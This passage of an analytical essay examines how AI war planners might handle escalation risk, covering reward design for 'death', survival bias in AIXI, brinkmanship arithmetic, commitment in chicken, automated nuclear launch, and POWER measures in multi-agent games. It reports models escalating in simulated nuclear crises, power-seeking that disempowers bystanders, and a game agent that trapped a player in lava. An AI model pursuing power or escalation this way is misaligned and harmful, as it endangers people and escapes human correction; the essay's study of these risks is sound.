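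But a score of 0 is bad only if the other scores are higher. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its total reward. They defined its death in two ways: either the environment stops sending it any information or reward, or it enters a state that it can't leave and that always gives a reward of 0. They proved that the agent assigns each course of action the same value under either definition. A designer who lets a simulation stop when the agent dies has therefore given death a value of 0, perhaps without noticing.

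The reward for death is fixed at 0. If the other rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent avoids certain death. If they are all lowered by 1, so that they run from −1 to 0, the agent seeks death as soon as it can. Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but this shift changes them because it leaves out the reward for death.

A war simulator could easily contain this mistake. Its designers might deduct points for casualties and for each day of fighting, and end the run at devastation. Every continuing war would then score below 0, while devastation would score 0. If every reward except devastation's is shifted down by 1 on the blocked ladder, settling averages −1/3 and successful escalation averages −1/7. Devastation, at 0, is the best result of all, and escalating has a higher average than settling whatever the value of *p*.

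The remedy is to give devastation an explicit and very low value, but how low is a matter of judgement. At −5 the limit on *p* is 3.3 per cent, and at −100 about 0.2 per cent. With values like these, the planner's restraint depends on whether it can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one of three in a thousand. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of nuclear escalation that precisely. A designer who never wants a planner to cross a certain threshold would do better to forbid the step than to rely on a large negative number.

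Experience may also lower a planner's estimate of *p*. Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could build. They proved that as AIXI survives longer, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course tends towards 0, whatever the true chance is. It may still expect to die if it acts differently.

An example shows how this could matter on the blocked ladder. A planner thinks that escalating carries either no risk of devastation or a 10 per cent risk, and considers the two equally likely, so its estimate of *p* is 5 per cent. With devastation valued at −5, this is above the limit of 3.3 per cent, and the planner would do better on average to settle. It then studies ten past crises in which somebody escalated and no devastation followed. If the risk were 10 per cent, the probability of such a record would be 0.9¹⁰,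 or 35 per cent, so the planner now gives the risky possibility a weight of only 26 per cent. Its estimate of *p* falls to 2.6 per cent, and escalating now does better on average. The ten crises are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem, because if one of them had ended in general destruction, there might be no planner left to study the record.

### Planners with limited aims

A commander would probably give a planner a single aim, such as keeping the island, rather than a goal that ranks every state of the world. Having a single aim is different from having a limit on the force the planner may use. *Dangerous Thresholds* says nearly all wars involve limits on force, and notes that even in the Second World War most of the countries fighting usually respected neutral territory and left some weapons unused.

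A planner with a limited aim stays at the bottom of the ladder if that aim is already met there. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that is rewarded only for being in its starting state, and so learns to stay there. Similarly, a planner that holds the island on rung 1 and has no other goal has no reason to climb any of the three ladders. On the blocked ladder, if one of the two settlements secures the island, escalation adds only a risk of losing it, so the planner won't escalate for any *p* above 0.

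The planner accepts far more risk if no settlement secures the island and escalation might. If the island is worth 1 and every other outcome, including devastation, is worth 0, then settling is worth 0 and escalating is worth 1 − *p*. The planner would accept even a 99 per cent risk of devastation, because it values losing the island and losing everything equally. With devastation at −5, it would still accept any risk below one in six, or 17 per cent, about five times the limit for the average random goal.

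The missing number is the value of a compromise. If the best available settlement is worth *v* and securing the island is worth 1, the planner escalates when

*p* < (1 − *v*) / (1 − *d*).

With *v* at 0.8, the limit is 20 per cent when devastation is worth 0 and 3.3 per cent when it is worth −5. Designers who want a limited aim to restrain the planner therefore have to score partial success as well as victory, and give some weight to things outside that aim.

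They might instead tell the planner to accept any result that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli show that this doesn't remove the tendency towards larger sets of outcomes. On the reversible ladder with five random rewards, a planner that picks at random among all the states worth at least 1/2 is equally likely to pick any of the five, so it still leaves rung 1 four times in five. It leaves less often if it stays put when the present state is good enough and looks elsewhere only when it isn't. Rung 1 falls short for half of goals, and in 15 out of 16 of those cases at least one other state is good enough, so the planner leaves rung 1 for 47 per cent of goals. With the bar at 0.2 instead of 1/2, it leaves for 20 per cent. The reduction comes more from the preference for the status quo than from the modest standard.

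Aims can also grow during a war. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls the adoption of more extreme objectives "political escalation". Larger aims can rally the public and reassure allies, but they can also make the enemy more hostile. They change the planner's calculation even if the forces stay where they are. Commanders who began by wanting to keep the island might decide, after heavy losses, that they must also remove the government that attacked it, so a settlement that met the first aim is no longer enough. If they score the new aim as all or nothing, with devastation at −5, a planner that would have refused any risk of devastation the day before will now accept a risk of up to 17 per cent.

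## How an opponent changes the value of having options

Nobody reacted to the planner on any of the three ladders. Without an opponent, an extra option can't do harm, because an agent that doesn't want it can ignore it. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, therefore never falls when an agent gains a move and nothing else changes. This rule doesn't hold when there is an opponent, because the opponent's actions depend on what the agent can do.

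The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain by restricting its own choices, as long as the other side sees the restriction and believes it. One way is to hand the decision to somebody with different motives. In one of Schelling's examples, extortionists send thugs and sadists to collect the money, because victims can't expect such people to relent.

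### Chicken without a steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each must decide whether to yield by swerving. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B yields | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A refuses | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each driver expects the other to refuse with probability *p*. Yielding is worth −*p*, and refusing is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 per cent. The only equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike is therefore for each to refuse 10 per cent of the time. They then crash 1 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. In two other equilibria, one driver always refuses and the other always yields, but the game doesn't determine which driver gets to refuse.

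Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, so A can no longer yield. B sees this and must choose between yielding, for −1, and not yielding, for −10. B yields, and A gets +1. Removing an option has improved A's result. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) takes the image of the discarded steering wheel from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966).

A one-agent model would not include this gain, because B would still refuse to swerve one time in ten and A would still expect −0.1 without the wheel. That would be correct if B hadn't seen the wheel go out of the window. A would then gain nothing, and the chance of a crash would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

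The trick would help either driver alone, but it also works badly if both know it. Suppose each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other has done. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and expect −0.1 each. If only one does, that driver gets +1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they crash. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each throws out the wheel about 11 per cent of the time, and the chance of a crash is 2 per cent. Each driver then expects about −0.2, roughly double the expected loss in the ordinary game.

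*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) finds that extra options can lower a player's equilibrium payoff when both sides choose at the same time, but don't lower the payoff the player can secure by committing first. But in *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), a leader who must commit and has only a limited choice of commitments can end up worse off than in the worst equilibrium of the game without commitment.

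### Promises and automatic responses

Governments can't rule out backing down, but they can make it more damaging to themselves. A leader who publicly promises to defend an island will lose face at home by giving it up. Political scientists call this loss of face an audience cost.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that such promises can lead to more war in two ways. If the audience cost is very high, even a government that cares little about the island will fight for it. This deters most challengers, but if a challenger can't be deterred, the government has to fight a war it would rather have avoided by conceding. If the audience cost is too low, governments bluff and challengers test them, which leads to war when the government wasn't bluffing. A defender can therefore be better off with a lower limit on the audience cost it can create.

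They propose that a government commit in advance to how it will signal, but not to whether it will fight. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a rule that links its later assessment to visible, costly actions, such as raising an alert. When large audience costs aren't feasible, the rule improves the defender's expected result and makes war less likely. The signals can be inexpensive because the rule determines what they mean. If the government is likely to be resolute, the best rule has it take the costly action only when it is irresolute, so doing nothing signals resolve.

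Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated algorithms could enforce such a rule. This enforcement seems unreliable, since a government that lacked resolve would have strong reason to override the rule when following it would reveal that lack. An opponent that expected this would ignore the signal.

Automation could also commit a state to fighting. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing the human altogether would make a threat more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear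 strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the others that a computer would launch automatically.

Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher under the automated threat than under the other threat, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11 per cent. In a second public survey, which gave respondents less detail about who had the final say, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. Among 117 members of parliament, automation made no significant difference to the estimated risk, which was about 39 per cent either way, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz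 suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimate because nobody can bargain with a computer.

These effects are modest, and the scenario made them easier to find by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, the opponent would have to take the attacker's word for it or find out some other way. The surveys still suggest an uncomfortable reason for a government to give an AI planner less freedom to back down. The government would gain from this only while it stayed at peace or its opponent yielded, and it would lose the ability to correct a false alarm.

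### Brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, a state that can't commit itself to a disastrous act deliberately raises the risk of disaster instead. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers roped together. One can't believably threaten to jump, because they would both die, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other may then give in.

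Take the payoffs used earlier to illustrate Kroenig's theory, with winning worth 10, quitting 0 and nuclear war −90. A government with these payoffs should accept at most a 10 per cent risk of war, even if it is sure to win otherwise. Suppose each step it takes carries a 2 per cent risk. Five steps carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, and six carry 11.4 per cent. If the government knew that its opponent would give way only after the sixth step, it should quit before taking any steps, because the total risk would exceed 10 per cent.

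A planner that makes a new decision at each step, and expects the next step to win, would take all six steps because it values each one at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8. It would also take a thirty-fifth step, even though disaster is more likely than not over 35 steps.

A planner that has survived five steps can't undo those risks, so it is right to decide afresh and consider only the next step's 2 per cent risk. Its mistake is to keep expecting victory from the next step after five steps have failed to bring it. If the opponent gives way with probability *w* after a step that doesn't end in disaster, and the planner would otherwise quit, the step is worth 9.8*w* − 1.8. This is positive only when *w* is above 18 per cent.

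Suppose the planner at first thinks its opponent is equally likely to be stubborn or flexible. A stubborn opponent never gives way, while a flexible one gives way half the time after each step. The first step then has a 25 per cent chance of working and is worth taking. If it fails, the planner should raise its estimate that the opponent is stubborn from one half to two thirds. The next step would then have only a 17 per cent chance of working, so the planner should quit. Because it learns from a single refusal, its total risk is only 2 per cent.

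A planner can learn this lesson and still be trapped. If it is certain that six steps will win, it won't start. But if it takes one step by mistake, only five remain, and their combined risk of 9.6 per cent is just within its limit, so continuing is slightly better than quitting.

### When both sides choose how long to hold out

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) let both sides choose how far to go. The confrontation escalates until one side concedes or it reaches a random point at which disaster happens. Disaster is worth 0 to each side, conceding is worth 1, and prevailing is worth 1 plus a benefit that each side estimates privately. Sides with a higher estimate hold out longer.

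If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is 13 per cent. Larger war aims are dangerous here too. Doubling the benefit, so that estimates run from 0 to 2, raises the chance to 21 per cent.

Better knowledge of one's own stakes has the opposite effect. If both sides know less about what they would gain, so that their estimates run only from 0.25 to 0.75, the chance of disaster rises from 13 to 16 per cent. When they know more, those who learn that they have little to gain concede early, and those who learn that they have a lot to gain hold out. The early concessions matter more, because either side can end the confrontation alone. An AI adviser that helped both governments judge their interests could therefore make a crisis safer. But one government may well get such an adviser first, and Sorokin and Winter find that when the sides already differ,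 even a small improvement in one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely.

Another of their results is that the overall chance of disaster doesn't depend on how quickly risk rises along the scale. If each step becomes safer, both sides take more steps, and the total risk stays the same. This result depends on the assumption that the sides can adjust freely and care only about the risk and the prize, but it is a reason not to judge a planner by the risk of its individual recommendations.

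The sides in this model can only hold out, and a stronger army doesn't help. The political scientist Robert Powell also treated brinkmanship as a contest of resolve in a 1988 model, in which each side is uncertain about the other. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he added the ability to fight. A state that uses more force is more likely to prevail if the conflict stays limited, but it also raises the risk that the conflict will escalate further. A planner in the 2015 model therefore has to accept more risk to gain a military advantage, rather than only choosing how much risk to run.

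In an invented example with the same payoffs as before, a small force has a 40 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster, and a 2 per cent risk of disaster. A large force has a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 6 per cent risk. The small force is worth 2.1 and the large one 1.2, so the planner should hold back. If the large force's risk fell to 4 per cent, its value would rise to 3.1, and the planner should use it. Making escalation safer would then lead to more fighting and raise the risk of disaster from 2 per cent to 4 per cent.

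This makes military superiority more valuable than Jervis allowed, but only where the stronger side can use it without raising the risk too much. The example also assumes that the opponent does not respond.

In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models including GPT-5.2 and Claude commanded nuclear forces against one another. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after only 18 per cent of actions that reached the threshold of tactical nuclear use. The few threats that deterred came from models that had already shown they would follow through, and a strong arsenal alone didn't make threats credible.

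If an opponent has a 25 per cent chance of giving way, the highest risk worth taking for the payoffs above is 2.7 per cent, not 10 per cent. A planner that assumed its threats would usually work could set this limit almost four times too high. The simulations are weak evidence about how governments would respond, because nothing was at stake for the models and newer models have replaced those used. They are better evidence about what might happen if both sides relied on similar planners.

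### Measuring power with several agents

The driver without a steering wheel is a hard case for any measure of power. Logicians often define a player's power as the set of outcomes it can guarantee whatever the others do, and *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) uses this definition. A driver with a wheel can swerve to guarantee that there is no crash. Removing the wheel takes away that guarantee and adds no new ones, so by this definition the driver has only lost power, even though it wins.

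The definition misses what A gained because it allows for the worst B could do, including crashing on purpose. Another approach measures what an agent can achieve given how others are likely to behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) does this for people who share a world with an AI system. For each of many possible goals, it estimates the chance that a person will achieve it, given the AI's policy and what other people might want and do. It then combines these chances into one figure, in bits. In the related *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a person who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit.

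Using B's expected behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose each of the four outcomes of chicken is a possible goal for A. If A keeps the wheel and B refuses to swerve one time in ten, A can bring about its own victory or a double swerve with a 90 per cent chance, and its own defeat or a crash with a 10 per cent chance. The average is 50 per cent. Without the wheel, A is certain to win but can't bring about the other three outcomes, so the average falls to 25 per cent. Throwing out the wheel therefore halves A's power averaged over goals, even though it guarantees the outcome A wants.

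In a game of chicken, a planner that wanted to win would visibly throw out its steering wheel to pressure the other driver to swerve, whereas one that valued options for their own sake would keep it. The single-agent theorems can't capture this difference because they don't model an opponent.

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner extended POWER to games in 2021. They defined a player's POWER as how well the player could do against the strategies the other players are using, averaged over goals. When two players' interests are exactly opposed, so that their payoffs always add up to the same total, and both play as well as they can, neither can gain POWER unless the other loses some. Suppose an attacker chooses between two mountain passes and a defender can guard only one, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2, and the two figures add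 up to the 1 at stake. If the defender always guards the northern pass while the attacker still chooses at random, the attacker could get 1 by going south, and the defender could still get 1/2. The total is now 1.5, because the attacker hasn't yet exploited the defender's mistake.

Wars are different because both sides lose from devastation and both can gain from a settlement. In Edouard Harris and Simon Suo's gridworld experiments (2022), two agents with unrelated goals moved around a small grid. One represented a human, and the other an AI that had learned the best response to the human's behaviour. Positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to leave the human with less, even though their goals weren't opposed.

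An AI can have this effect while helping somebody. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that serves one simulated person while a bystander acts in the same environment. Helping the user can leave the bystander with less influence over the environment than they would have under a reference assistant. A planner serving one state could do the same to a neighbour as a side effect. The simulated people didn't change their behaviour in response, but a neighbouring state would, perhaps by arming, which could leave the planner with fewer options than it started with.

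### Taking options away from the opponent

*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) measures one player's power over another. In one of its examples, God makes a choice that decides Man's fate and Man has no choice to make, so God has total power over Man. RAND uses "escalation dominance" to mean that the opponent has no good reply, which is a weaker form of such power. The driver who has thrown out the wheel has escalation dominance in this sense, despite having fewer options than the other driver.

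In the three-rung game, A can weaken or strengthen B by removing one of its options, depending on which option it removes. In the changed version, B challenged A because it was willing to answer a climb to rung 2 with a climb to rung 3. If A could remove that reply, B would have to stop on rung 2 with −3, so it wouldn't challenge. In the original version, B was deterred. Suppose A removes B's option of stopping on rung 2, perhaps by making surrender impossible. If A climbs, B can then only go on to rung 3, where A loses 8. A therefore stays on rung 1, and B can safely challenge and get its +2.

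*The Limits of Limited Commitment* cites a related result from 2016, in which the economist Harry Pei found that a player who can restrict its opponent's actions, but can't reduce them to just one, sometimes does best by not restricting them at all.

Removing the right option can still be very effective. On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egyptian aircraft on the ground and took away Egypt's ability to fight an effective air campaign. *Changing the Game* (2026) treats this as deleting an action from the game. The effect didn't last. By 1973 Egypt and Syria had Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank weapons, and they inflicted unexpected losses on Israel in the first days of the Yom Kippur War. The 1967 attack also started a war. A planner that wanted to deny its opponent options would often have to escalate first, which a planner that only wanted options of its own might never need to do.

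Trying to increase one's own influence can lead to very different behavior from trying to reduce an opponent's. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) programmed a computer game character to do both. They measured influence by how many distinguishable results a character could bring about within three moves. When the two aims had equal weight and the character had a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own area and shot the player only if the player came in. When they doubled the weight on reducing the player's influence and cut the weight on increasing the character's own from 0.5 to 0.1, it left its area and hunted the player down.

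These were a few hand-picked demonstrations, and the character had a poor model of its opponent, assuming that the player moved at random and was as likely to walk into lava as to avoid it. But the demonstrations show a planner becoming aggressive when only the weights change. In another test, Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the character the ability to heal. It pushed the player into the lava, then healed the player just enough to survive but not enough to get out, because it could still influence a living player. When they reduced the weight on the character's own influence, it let the player die. A commander who told a planner to minimise the enemy's options would be asking for similar behaviour, and the planner might first remove the enemy's options for ending the war.
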